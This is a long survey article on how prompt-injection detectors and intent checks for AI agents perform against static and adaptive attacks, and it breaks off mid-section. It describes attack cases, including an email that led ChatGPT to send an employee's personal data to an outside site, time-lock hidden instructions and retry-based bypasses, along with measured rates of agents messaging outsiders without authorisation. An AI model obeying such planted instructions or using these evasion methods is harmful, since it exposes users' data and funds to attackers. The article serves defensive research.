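So at least one of these errors has a probability of a half or more. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make clear that the theorem applies only if such a pair of situations exists. Whether one exists in a given deployment depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. A trusted verifier that distinguishes the two situations removes the problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect indistinguishable pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

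### Avoidable misses

Unlike the supplier notices, many of the attacks that current detectors miss do differ in their text from harmless messages. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause, which either claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had authority to reply or said only that an automated reply would be fine. Using only the email text, two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard distinguished between the two kinds of email with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, close to guessing.

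The clauses are visibly different, so a classifier trained on such pairs could probably separate them. But it would flag claims of authority in general, including true ones, and the email alone may not be enough to tell which are true.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, setting each threshold so that the detector flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then applying the same threshold to other kinds of data. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. For the missed attacks, the detectors' average confidence that the text was harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test. An operator who sent only borderline scores to a human reviewer would catch almost none of these attacks.

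A controlled experiment suggested that plausible instructions passed because the detectors responded to harmful-sounding content rather than to the presence of an instruction inside a document. All three detectors passed, with high confidence, instructions that only changed the form of the model's answer, such as an instruction to translate it. A careful reader could notice that such an instruction doesn't belong at the end of an email, so better detectors should be able to catch more of these.

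However, a detector isn't always faulty when it is highly confident that a missed attack is harmless. Given only the text, the best score it could give each of the 1,000 supplier notices is 0.005, the actual share of frauds. That score implies a 99.5% probability that a notice is harmless, even for the fraudulent ones.

### Detecting a lie

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) makes a practical version of this argument. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person with a believable story. Many security specialists recommend an "AI firewall", a classifier that sorts incoming text into attacks and ordinary material. According to OpenAI, these classifiers usually miss well-developed attacks because identifying one is as hard as "detecting a lie or misinformation, and often without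 necessary context".

OpenAI describes an attack email that outside security researchers reported to it in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up about a reorganisation and lists several office tasks. One task is for ChatGPT to take an employee's personal details from the inbox and submit them to an outside site. The email also claims that the assistant has full authority to do this. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a process for new employees.

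This is good evidence that a plausible story can mislead an agent, but weaker evidence about classifiers, because OpenAI gives no detection rates for them. The email is also easier to catch than the supplier's notice because it discusses the assistant's permissions and names an outside destination for personal data. A rule about where the agent may send such data could stop the attack without assessing the story. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. It concludes that developers shouldn't rely on filtering inputs alone and should also limit the harm a deceived agent can do.

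### Correct form and correct meaning

The same gap exists in conventional software. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) examines trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of a system with different security assumptions, such as when an email reaches a company's payment system. Software at the boundary usually performs syntactic validation, which checks the data's format, protocol and digital signatures. Semantic validation checks whether a value is correct in its context.

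Kim and colleagues write Φ(A) for the facts established when an item A passes syntactic validation, and R(A) for the facts that the receiving system needs. There is a gap when

Φ(A) ⊭ R(A)

which means that the first set of facts doesn't guarantee the second. For the supplier's notice, Φ(A) might include a valid account number and a valid signature from the supplier's mail system. R(A) includes the fact that the supplier owns the account. The definition covers only checks that work as designed, so a missing or broken check is a different problem.

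Their main case is the attack on SolarWinds, whose software monitors computer networks. Attackers altered the process that built the company's updates, and SolarWinds signed a compromised update. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The signature was valid, but it didn't establish that SolarWinds had built the update from the source code it intended to use.

Kim and colleagues examined 75 security incidents from 2014 to 2025 and sorted the missing facts into four dimensions. An incident could involve more than one dimension. The last column of this table shows how each dimension applies to the supplier's notice.

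| Dimension | Incidents | What remains unknown about the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 64 | Whether the supplier sent it |
| Spatial | 62 | Whether the money will reach the supplier |
| Temporal | 40 | Whether the sender still works for the supplier |
| Interpretation | 59 | Whether an email should be able to change a payment record |

These counts describe the kinds of gap but don't measure how common gaps are, because the researchers excluded six incidents that had no working validation at the relevant boundary. Their method is for reviewing designs before they are built, so it can't flag a fraudulent email when one arrives.

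Kim and colleagues trace each gap back to the boundary where it first appears, which helps in deciding where to put a control. In the supplier example, the account number already matches the list when the agent makes the payment, so the payment looks wrong only in hindsight. The missing fact was first missing when the agent updated the record, so the company should require confirmation at that step.

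### Two impossibility claims

Some researchers have tried to prove that detectors must fail. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), a draft, considers "finite syntactic systems", which have a finite set of symbols, starting statements and rules for rewriting one expression as another. The theorem assumes that the system never derives both a statement and its negation, and that it can express enough arithmetic to encode statements about itself as numbers. Buono concludes that there is at least one true statement about the system's own limits that the system can't derive.

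The argument builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Buono applies the new theorem to firewalls, virus scanners and content filters, and concludes that each has blind spots it cannot identify.

Deployed detectors don't fit these assumptions well. A phrase filter matches patterns, and a classifier computes a score. Neither derives statements or their negations, so it is unclear what coherence would mean for them. A list of phrases also can't do arithmetic about its own rules. Buono replies that a system too simple for the theorem to apply is even worse off, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

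Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem concerns what a system can prove about itself and gives no error rate. If a form allows only ten possible messages, a filter that stores the correct decision for each one makes no mistakes, even though it can't prove anything about its own limits.

The proof also appears to contain a mistake. It relies on the claim that a system can't prove that an expression matches none of its rules. But anyone can check this by comparing the expression with a finite list, and a system with enough arithmetic to satisfy Buono's own assumption can prove simple facts of this kind. Gödel's theorem still holds, but it has no bearing on how many fraudulent emails a detector misses.

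Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters directly in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long calculation to open. In the standard version, the solver must square a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut because they know the prime factors of n. In the construction by Ball and colleagues, a harmful prompt reads like an ordinary one but conceals a locked instruction that only the model, not the filter, has time to open.

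The assumption about speed is realistic, since most detectors are far smaller than the models they protect. It is also reasonable to assume that time-lock puzzles are secure. But the model that Ball and colleagues construct is unusual. It recovers the hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys the result, and they acknowledge that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". An ordinary model has no such routine. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that any particular detector fails for the model it protects.

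A further proof shows that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with far more computing time can't recognise the harmful prompts. Another shows that filters on a model's output can fail even if they run for longer than the model does, but it relies on a model and a measure of harm constructed for the proof.

Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed artificial, including one used to steal over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. A similar but milder problem already occurs whenever a model can decode text that its detector can't. For example, Reflex-Guard missed most Base64 attacks when its developers removed its decoding step.

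The supplier's notice is a different problem because it hides nothing. With enough time, a filter could solve a time-lock puzzle and find the instruction inside, but no amount of computing can identify the owner of a bank account from an email that doesn't contain that information. Of the three theorems, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's is the most useful for a deployed detector, because an operator can check whether its condition holds by listing what the system can verify.

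### Missing understanding and missing evidence

Researchers give two main explanations for why a plausible instruction can pass all three layers. One is that the layers don't interpret intent, so they can't determine whether an instruction serves the user's purpose. Intent checks try to do this. The other is that the layers have no evidence of who authorised the instruction.

One way to separate these cases is to imagine an expert who reads both the user's request and the suspicious message. In OpenAI's example, the expert would see that sending an employee's details to an outside site has nothing to do with researching the day's emails, so better understanding would be enough to catch the injection. But the same expert could know exactly what a company wants from its accounts assistant and still be unable to tell a genuine supplier notice from a fraudulent one.

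Agents do often fail at understanding. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave three models 100 email threads in which a colleague, without any deception, requested an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Newer models may need less explicit instructions, but no instruction from the user would reveal who owns the supplier's new account.

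A check can judge intent accurately and still not establish whether the source of an instruction has the authority to give it. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that orders ingredients for dinner. A recipe website contains an instruction about which of the user's payment methods to use. The purchase serves the user's goal, but the website has no authority to choose the payment method.

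Their formal definition doesn't capture this example. It requires every action to serve the user's goal, and it allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the action serves that goal. Any action that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the condition on sources never excludes anything. Siu and colleagues need an exception like this because an agent that follows a recipe has to accept the website's oven temperature. Simply dividing sources into trusted and untrusted can't allow the temperature and forbid the choice of card.

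A better rule would tie each source's authority to particular decisions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with permission to send something to a partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The agent can use the directory to identify the contact because it already has permission to send to that person. Copying in Bob would add a new recipient, which the document doesn't have the authority to do.

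In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) build this idea into a benchmark of 90 cases. They count planted content as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, even if it contains no command. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute includes a claim for a $1,074.99 refund, but the platform's order record allows only $899.99. The user has told the agent to take the amount from the order record.

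With no defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time. A defence that enforced a policy on tool calls only reduced this to 15.4%. The agent had to issue a refund anyway, so the attack only needed to change the amount. Another defence, which detected and removed injected text, cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that directly stated what the agent should do, but 12.1% of attacks that made a false claim about the current situation still succeeded.

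These failures were avoidable because every user request either settled the disputed decision or named a record or procedure that did. Evidence of authority helps little if the agent doesn't consult it and no other check enforces it, so the two explanations overlap in practice. An agent with good understanding would recognise that a supplier's email can't confirm its own claim and hold the change until someone phoned the supplier.

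*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats injection and authorisation as complementary problems. An agent would need rules about which data it may use even if nobody could trick it, but perfect rules would not stop someone from manipulating it into actions the rules allow.

An approved supplier can get past both kinds of check with an invoice for work it never did, because it has authority to send invoices and the user wants invoices paid. Zhang and colleagues would call this misinformation rather than injection, because the source is making a false claim about something it is entitled to report.

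## How do these defences perform against testers who know about them?

Most of the detection rates so far come from static tests, in which researchers write a fixed set of attacks without regard to the defence and count how many succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the attack to the defence. Adaptive tests better reflect the risk an operator faces, because someone whose fraudulent email fails can send a different one.

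Researchers call attackers "adaptive" if they know how the defence works, or if they refine an attack by trying it repeatedly on the target. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two senses. A spammer might send hundreds of variations without learning which detector a company runs, while a former employee might know the detector but get only one chance.

Repeated attempts help even an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, for the same reason that false alarms add up when an agent reads many items. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a static test measures an attack success rate of 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

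### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive tests of 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated testers and ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Against the agent defences, the main automated tester had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any attempt achieved the attacker's goal. The table compares the tester's results with those of a single static attack, for two of the models in the study. Model Armor is a commercial detector from Google. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with no attack present.

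| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Clean tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

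The GPT-5 Mini columns show most clearly how static tests can mislead. With no defence, the model resisted every static attack, but the adaptive tester broke 75% of the scenarios. Anyone who ran only the static test with a detector in front of this model could have credited the detector with a perfect score that the model gets without it.

PIGuard did best of the detectors, but Gemini completed only 39% of clean tasks with it running. He et al. found no loss on clean tasks when they ran PIGuard with a small model, Qwen3-4B, so the two groups may have configured it differently.

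Nasr and colleagues explain that many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful and did not clearly try to override the user's request. A detector that sees such a text out of context can't flag it without also flagging many more harmless texts. The supplier's notice is hard to detect for the same reason. The testers could try anything, including encodings and foreign languages, and plausible office prose was among the things that worked.

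None of the 12 defences was a policy compliance checker. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these designs suit a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. The results are strong evidence against relying on detectors, special prompts or extra training, but they provide little evidence about rules on actions.

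### Data Sentinel and MELON

Two of the 12 defences rely on a secret kept from the attacker. One of them, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under test, and flags the text if the model fails. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The automated tester got past it in every case, and the target model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Those tasks involved sorting short texts, not using tools. On AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that Data Sentinel lowered the average success of even static attacks on Qwen3-4B only from 33% to 23%.

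MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. It raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, because a call made without the user's request was probably prompted by the data. In tests by He and colleagues, static attacks had an average success rate of 3.9% against MELON.

Nasr and colleagues tested MELON against both kinds of adaptive tester. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, a tester that knew nothing about MELON broke 76% of scenarios through repeated attempts, and one that knew the design broke 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore gave only limited protection.

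### How much the testers could see

After each attempt, the automated tester received the detector's decision and confidence score. This is realistic for three of the four detectors. Anyone can download ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard or PIGuard, so an attacker who knows which one a company uses can collect the same scores in private. For Model Armor, the attacker would need access to Google's service.

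The tester also saw how the agent responded, which is less realistic. Someone who emails a company's AI accounts assistant may learn only whether a payment arrived, and a series of odd emails could alert the staff. If the agent is a commercial product, an attacker could rehearse on another copy, but that copy would lack the company's own data and rules.

The human contest shows that attackers don't need scores to get past a defence. Nasr and colleagues did not tell participants that a defence might be running, although they could see the user's task and watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated tester attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the automated tester succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

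However, most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, the success rate was at most 2.4% for every model, so a static test built from the same submissions would have made MELON look excellent, even though participants found 69 successful injections.

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A 90% success rate therefore describes what a determined attacker can achieve under favourable conditions, and doesn't predict what share of the attacks a company receives will succeed.

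### Silent Failures

Published attack success rates can also be much too high. Shaw's September 2026 audit cut one from 21.7% to 1.2% just by rescoring the same runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier benchmark had reported 62.8%. Shaw ran this model again, this time ensuring that every attack text was in place, and none of the 43 attacks succeeded, even though the model read the planted text in 41 of them.

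That 0% applies only to those 43 attacks, which Shaw calls subtle, and Shaw warns against reading it as proof of safety. He et al. measured an average of 13.5% for the same model on AgentDojo, with five static attacks and no defence.

Shaw also compared three defences on GPT-5.6 Terra. The first checks each tool call's arguments and rejects, for example, destructive database commands. The second gives the agent only the tools that the user's request seems to need. The third is a model judge, a second language model that compares each call with the request.

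| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 43 | Harmless tasks that failed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Argument checks | 1 | 3 |
| Tool restriction | 0 | 3 |
| Model judge | 1 | 6 |

Tool restriction has the best figures, but they don't establish that it is the best defence. Only one attack succeeded against the undefended agent, so even a perfect defence could prevent only one. With 43 attacks on each side, if none succeed against the defended agent, at least six must succeed against the undefended one for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level (Fisher's exact test). If the true undefended rate is about 2.3%, it would take roughly 340 attacks per defence to have a four-in-five chance of confirming that a perfect defence works.

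With the judge, the agent also failed only two more harmless tasks than it did with no defence. The judge's individual decisions are better evidence. It blocked 6% of legitimate calls and did not stop the attack that succeeded. Shaw counts every failed harmless task as a false rejection, even the four that the undefended agent failed, which repeats a fault the audit had found in the earlier benchmark.

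### INFUSE

Choosing cases where attacks often work is one way to make comparisons more informative. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Its benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing and deploying software, and 56 attacks planted in files, settings and command output. With no defence, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across 19 models.

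To compare defences, Nguyen and colleagues took five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Telling the model to obey only the user's request, with a reminder after each step | 14.3% |
| Labelling untrusted text | about 26% |
| Rewriting untrusted text in neutral language | about 42% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
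| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

The last two are general classifiers of harmful content, which Nguyen and colleagues used to look for injections. Their poor results don't carry over to dedicated detectors such as PIGuard.

The comparison is rough. Four of the five models were tested with the three middle defences on only seven of the ten tasks, so the rates don't all cover the same cases. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded, and in a check it missed 24 of the 60 cases in which human reviewers said the agent had complied. Its error rate would have to differ a lot between defences to explain the gap between 14% and 44%.

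A bigger concern is that all the attacks were fixed in advance. The two most successful defences closely resemble Spotlighting, which marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. When Nasr and colleagues tested these with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive tester broke 99% of scenarios protected by Spotlighting and 95% of those protected by Prompt Sandwiching. Clear instructions are easy to add and evidently stop many attacks that weren't designed to get around them, but an operator shouldn't expect them to stop someone who keeps trying.

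Nguyen and colleagues also adapted two systems that restrict actions, Progent and CaMeL, and neither measurably lowered the attack success rate. This is surprising because Progent had done well on AgentDojo. However, AgentDojo's tools each do one thing, whereas a terminal command can do almost anything. Some of the attacks also ask for a small change to a project's files, such as a different version number, and a rule that lets a coding agent edit those files will often allow the attacker's edit too.

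Progent appeared to raise attack success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%. Sonnet's undefended runs on the main benchmark often hit a spending limit and ended early, so the low 6.5% rate may be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions to their own versions of the two systems.

They also replayed 456 successful cases in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, and only 22% succeeded again. A fixed attack can fail just because the software around the model has changed, so a poor fit between the attack and the agent may partly explain a low success rate.

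### Thousands of attacks or a few repeated

A large number of test attacks is less impressive if most of them are rewordings of the same attack. A study by He and colleagues found that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks became easier to hijack in three of four tests (reported by Zorz in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, November 2026).

He and colleagues used two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to generate attacks on Qwen3-4B across 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each tool's attacks and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. The worst of the three succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the copy trained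 on RL-Hammer's.

As Zorz points out, that is 19 of the 40 tasks against 11, and the researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. In the other three comparisons, which used a different model or training method, the gap was only one or two tasks. The results are good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't reliably produce a better defence, but weak evidence that it produces a worse one.

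The proposed explanation is that a tool keeps reusing a trick once it works. To test this, He and colleagues had a language model sort the attacks by strategy and rate how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2 for Qwen3-4B. The score for PISmith's collection stopped improving after the first two of nine stages, although the tool kept adding successful attacks.

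He and colleagues built a tool that earns an extra reward for finding a new strategy, and its collection reached about 0.6. Training on that collection gave the lowest worst-case attack success in all four comparisons. That collection was also the largest of the three, so size isn't harmful in itself, and the experiment can't fully separate the benefits of variety from those of size.

Repetition affects testing as well as training. If the outcomes of any two attacks in a test have correlation r, a standard formula for clustered samples gives the number of independent attacks that would be equally informative:

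effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 attacks and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the effective number of independent attacks is about 10. A vendor could truthfully report that its agent resisted 1,000 attacks, even though this is only about as much evidence as resisting 10 unrelated ones.

### What a low attack success rate is worth

Attack success rates against Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection, depend heavily on the tester. In INFUSE, 7.8% of fixed attacks succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version. Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 96% of their tasks against the same version. A repeated attack by He and colleagues succeeded on 12.5% of their tasks against the 8-billion-parameter version.

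The last two tests were both adaptive, but He and colleagues used a small model with 4 billion parameters to write the attacks and allowed about 250 attempts, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowed 800. The tasks and model sizes also differed, so the attacker's strength may not explain the whole gap. Still, a report of adaptive testing means little unless it describes the attacker. He and colleagues' own defence let through at most 10% of repeated attacks, but that result calls for the same caution because the attacker models were equally small and had no instructions written for that defence.

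A low attack success rate on a static test shows that a particular set of attacks rarely works against a particular agent, provided that the attacks reached it. This is useful because many real attackers copy each other. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came mostly from 54 templates, and a defence that stops those templates prevents real harm. But a low rate doesn't show that an attacker who targets one company will fail.

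One verified success in an adaptive test proves that the defence can be bypassed, but a failure shows only that this tester didn't find a way through within its budget. An operator can still learn more from a well-equipped tester's failed attempt than from thousands of blocked copies of known attacks, though neither guarantees that the defence is secure.

### Whether another layer helps

Nasr and colleagues say their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but they give figures only for individual defences. The argument for combining defences usually multiplies their miss rates, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

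Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks that examine the same input and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.4, then 4.6% of attacks get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were uncorrelated. The second check still stops more than half of the attacks that the first lets through.

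In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on an agent's proposed actions miss the same ones. The data included 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these, and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 pattern rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

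Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges are worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge about 2.1. Pairing judges from different companies made little difference. The rules presumably did better because they work in a different way, by matching patterns instead of interpreting the action.

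A check can be independent and still perform poorly. The rules missed 53% on a collection of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for. Adding rules for cloud computing cut their overall misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. An operator who judged the new rules by their own score would have seen an improvement, even though the stack had gained nothing. Yang also used a fixed set of actions, and warns that someone familiar with the rules could word an action to avoid matching any of their patterns.

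Errors can be correlated because some attacks are hard for every check to detect. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are plausible business instructions. Each of three checks misses 5% of the crude attacks and 95% of the plausible ones, and the checks' errors are independent within each kind. Each check then misses 14% of attacks overall, and multiplying the three rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.3%. The actual rate is 8.6%, about 30 times higher, because nearly every plausible attack that passes one check also passes the others. An attacker who notices this and sends only plausible attacks gets 86% of them past all three checks.

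Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar pattern in seven defences against jailbreaks. With the one strong classifier excluded, how easily the undefended model complied with each harmful request accounted for 71% of the association between the defences' failures. The full stack also performed worse than predicted from the defences' individual results. It let through more attacks than predicted wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, and it refused 83% of harmless test prompts instead of the predicted 60%.

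These two studies cover action checks and jailbreak defences, and neither tested a syntactic filter, an embedding-space detector and a policy compliance checker together. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the layers around an agent fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

Adding a second detector that reads the same email brings more false alarms, and it will tend to miss the same plausible attacks. A check against something the attacker doesn't control, such as a confirmed list of bank accounts, can catch attacks that look ordinary in the text. Replacing one of the three checks in the example with one that missed only 20% of plausible attacks would reduce the share getting through from 86% to 18%.

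## Can a checker verify what an instruction is for?

An intent check compares an instruction or action with what the user asked for or what the agent was deployed to do. Syntactic filters, text detectors and fixed policies don't make this comparison. Purposes are hard to write as rules in code, so a language model usually makes it. Intent checks are appealing because an attacker can keep rewording an injection but still has to make the agent do something the user didn't want.

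### PromptSleuth

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, describe a detector that ignores wording and compares tasks. A language model carries out three steps:

1. It summarises the trusted text and the untrusted text as tasks of two to five words each, such as "manage calendar" or "send email". This removes odd phrasing, padding and disguised characters.
2. It labels each pair of a trusted task and an untrusted task as related or unrelated.
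3. It groups the related tasks. If an untrusted task remains outside the group, PromptSleuth flags the whole input.

For an assistant that manages email, "reply to email" would be related and "disable antivirus" would not.

In the threat model, the trusted text is the developer's system prompt, and the attacker is a customer who can submit as many prompts as they like and learn from the replies. Protecting an agent that reads a company's email would require treating the user's request as the trusted text and each tool result as the untrusted text.

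Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark with three levels of difficulty. The Easy level uses known attack techniques, and the Medium level adds newer ones, such as emotional pressure on the model. Prompts at both levels contain one task each. The Hard level mixes legitimate and injected tasks in the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues tried eight existing defences on it. Four are prompt templates, which add reminders or separators around the untrusted text. The others are SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injection; PromptArmor, which uses a general language model as a filter; and Data Sentinel and its untrained forerunner, Known-Answer Detection. Most of the eight did well on the Easy level. The table gives the results they report for the other two levels.

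| Defence | Medium: harmless flagged | Medium: attacks missed | Hard: harmless flagged | Hard: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four prompt templates | 100% | 88–99% | 83–90% | 31–38% |
| Known-Answer Detection | 0% | 100% | not stated | not stated |
| SecAlign | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Data Sentinel | 40% | 55% | 100% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | not stated | 12% | 12% | 35% |

The Medium results for the templates look wrong, because a detector that flags every harmless prompt and misses nearly every attack would be close to perfect if its decisions were reversed. The templates and SecAlign don't flag prompts themselves, so the researchers must have inferred decisions from the model's output, and that step may have caused the error. The overall and per-level results also can't describe the same prompts, because Data Sentinel missed 67% of attacks across the whole benchmark, more than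 it missed at any single level.

PromptSleuth did much better than all of these on the whole benchmark. With GPT-5-mini as its model, it missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts. With the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini, it still missed almost no attacks but flagged 14% of harmless prompts, mainly because it misclassified task-like passages in the data as injected tasks.

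On AgentDojo, which was harder, the GPT-5-mini version of PromptSleuth missed 3.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of harmless items. If one in a thousand tool results contained an injection, it would raise about 25 false alarms for every correct one. Wang and colleagues argue that PromptSleuth's alarms are almost always correct because it misses so few attacks, but a low miss rate doesn't show that.

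Some AgentDojo attacks barely change the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of booking the cheapest hotel and booking the most expensive one, which look nearly the same in a short summary. They recommend a more precise system prompt for such cases. The supplier's notice has the same problem, since "update supplier details" is clearly related to "pay supplier invoices" no matter who owns the new account.

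### Task Shield and AlignmentCheck

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, check the agent's actions as well as the text it reads. A language model first extracts every instruction from each message, including implied ones. It then gives each instruction e a score c(e, t) between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each task t that the user requested, and adds the scores:

C(e) = Σₜ c(e, t)

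Task Shield treats an instruction as misaligned only if its total score is zero. If the user wants to book a meeting room, for example, a call that looks up free rooms scores highly even though it books nothing. When the agent proposes a misaligned tool call, Task Shield blocks it and reminds the agent what the user wanted. When a tool result contains a misaligned instruction, Task Shield passes the result to the agent with a warning.

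The zero threshold lets the agent take indirect steps towards a goal, but it also lets an injected instruction pass if the model scores it as even slightly connected to the user's request.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. The percentages for the four settings imply that 13 of the 629 attacks still succeeded, 9 of them in banking. This may be because users and attackers in banking often want the same kind of action, such as a payment, so the attacker's instruction looks relevant.

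These tests were static. Task Shield uses language models both to extract instructions and to score them, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could exploit this reliance.

AlignmentCheck, part of the open-source toolkit LlamaFirewall, audits an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that someone has hijacked its goal. It takes the user's original request as the authorised objective (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*). Unlike PromptSleuth, it can ignore an injection that had no effect, because it checks what the agent did.

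### PromptArmor and AlignSentinel

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It uses an ordinary language model to detect whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected part. Software then finds that passage in the original, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it so the agent can carry on with the rest of the document. The filtering model mostly looks for text that reads like an instruction, but it can also use the user's task to identify an instruction that doesn't belong.

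With GPT-4.1 as the filter, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results on AgentDojo and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. The attack success rate fell from 54.5% to zero, even though Shi and colleagues counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four attacks worked.

Error rates depend heavily on the choice of model. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of contaminated results at first, and 16% after the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. The smallest Qwen3 model flagged 63% of clean results when it answered directly and missed 76% of contaminated ones when it reasoned first. Wang and colleagues found that PromptArmor missed 11.7% of attacks in their own AgentDojo test, perhaps because they used a different model.

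AgentDojo is a favourable test for PromptArmor because its documents rarely contain instructions that the agent should follow. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, address this weakness. (This is a different Jia from the one who led Task Shield.) They divide inputs into three classes:

- A misaligned instruction tries to override the intended task.
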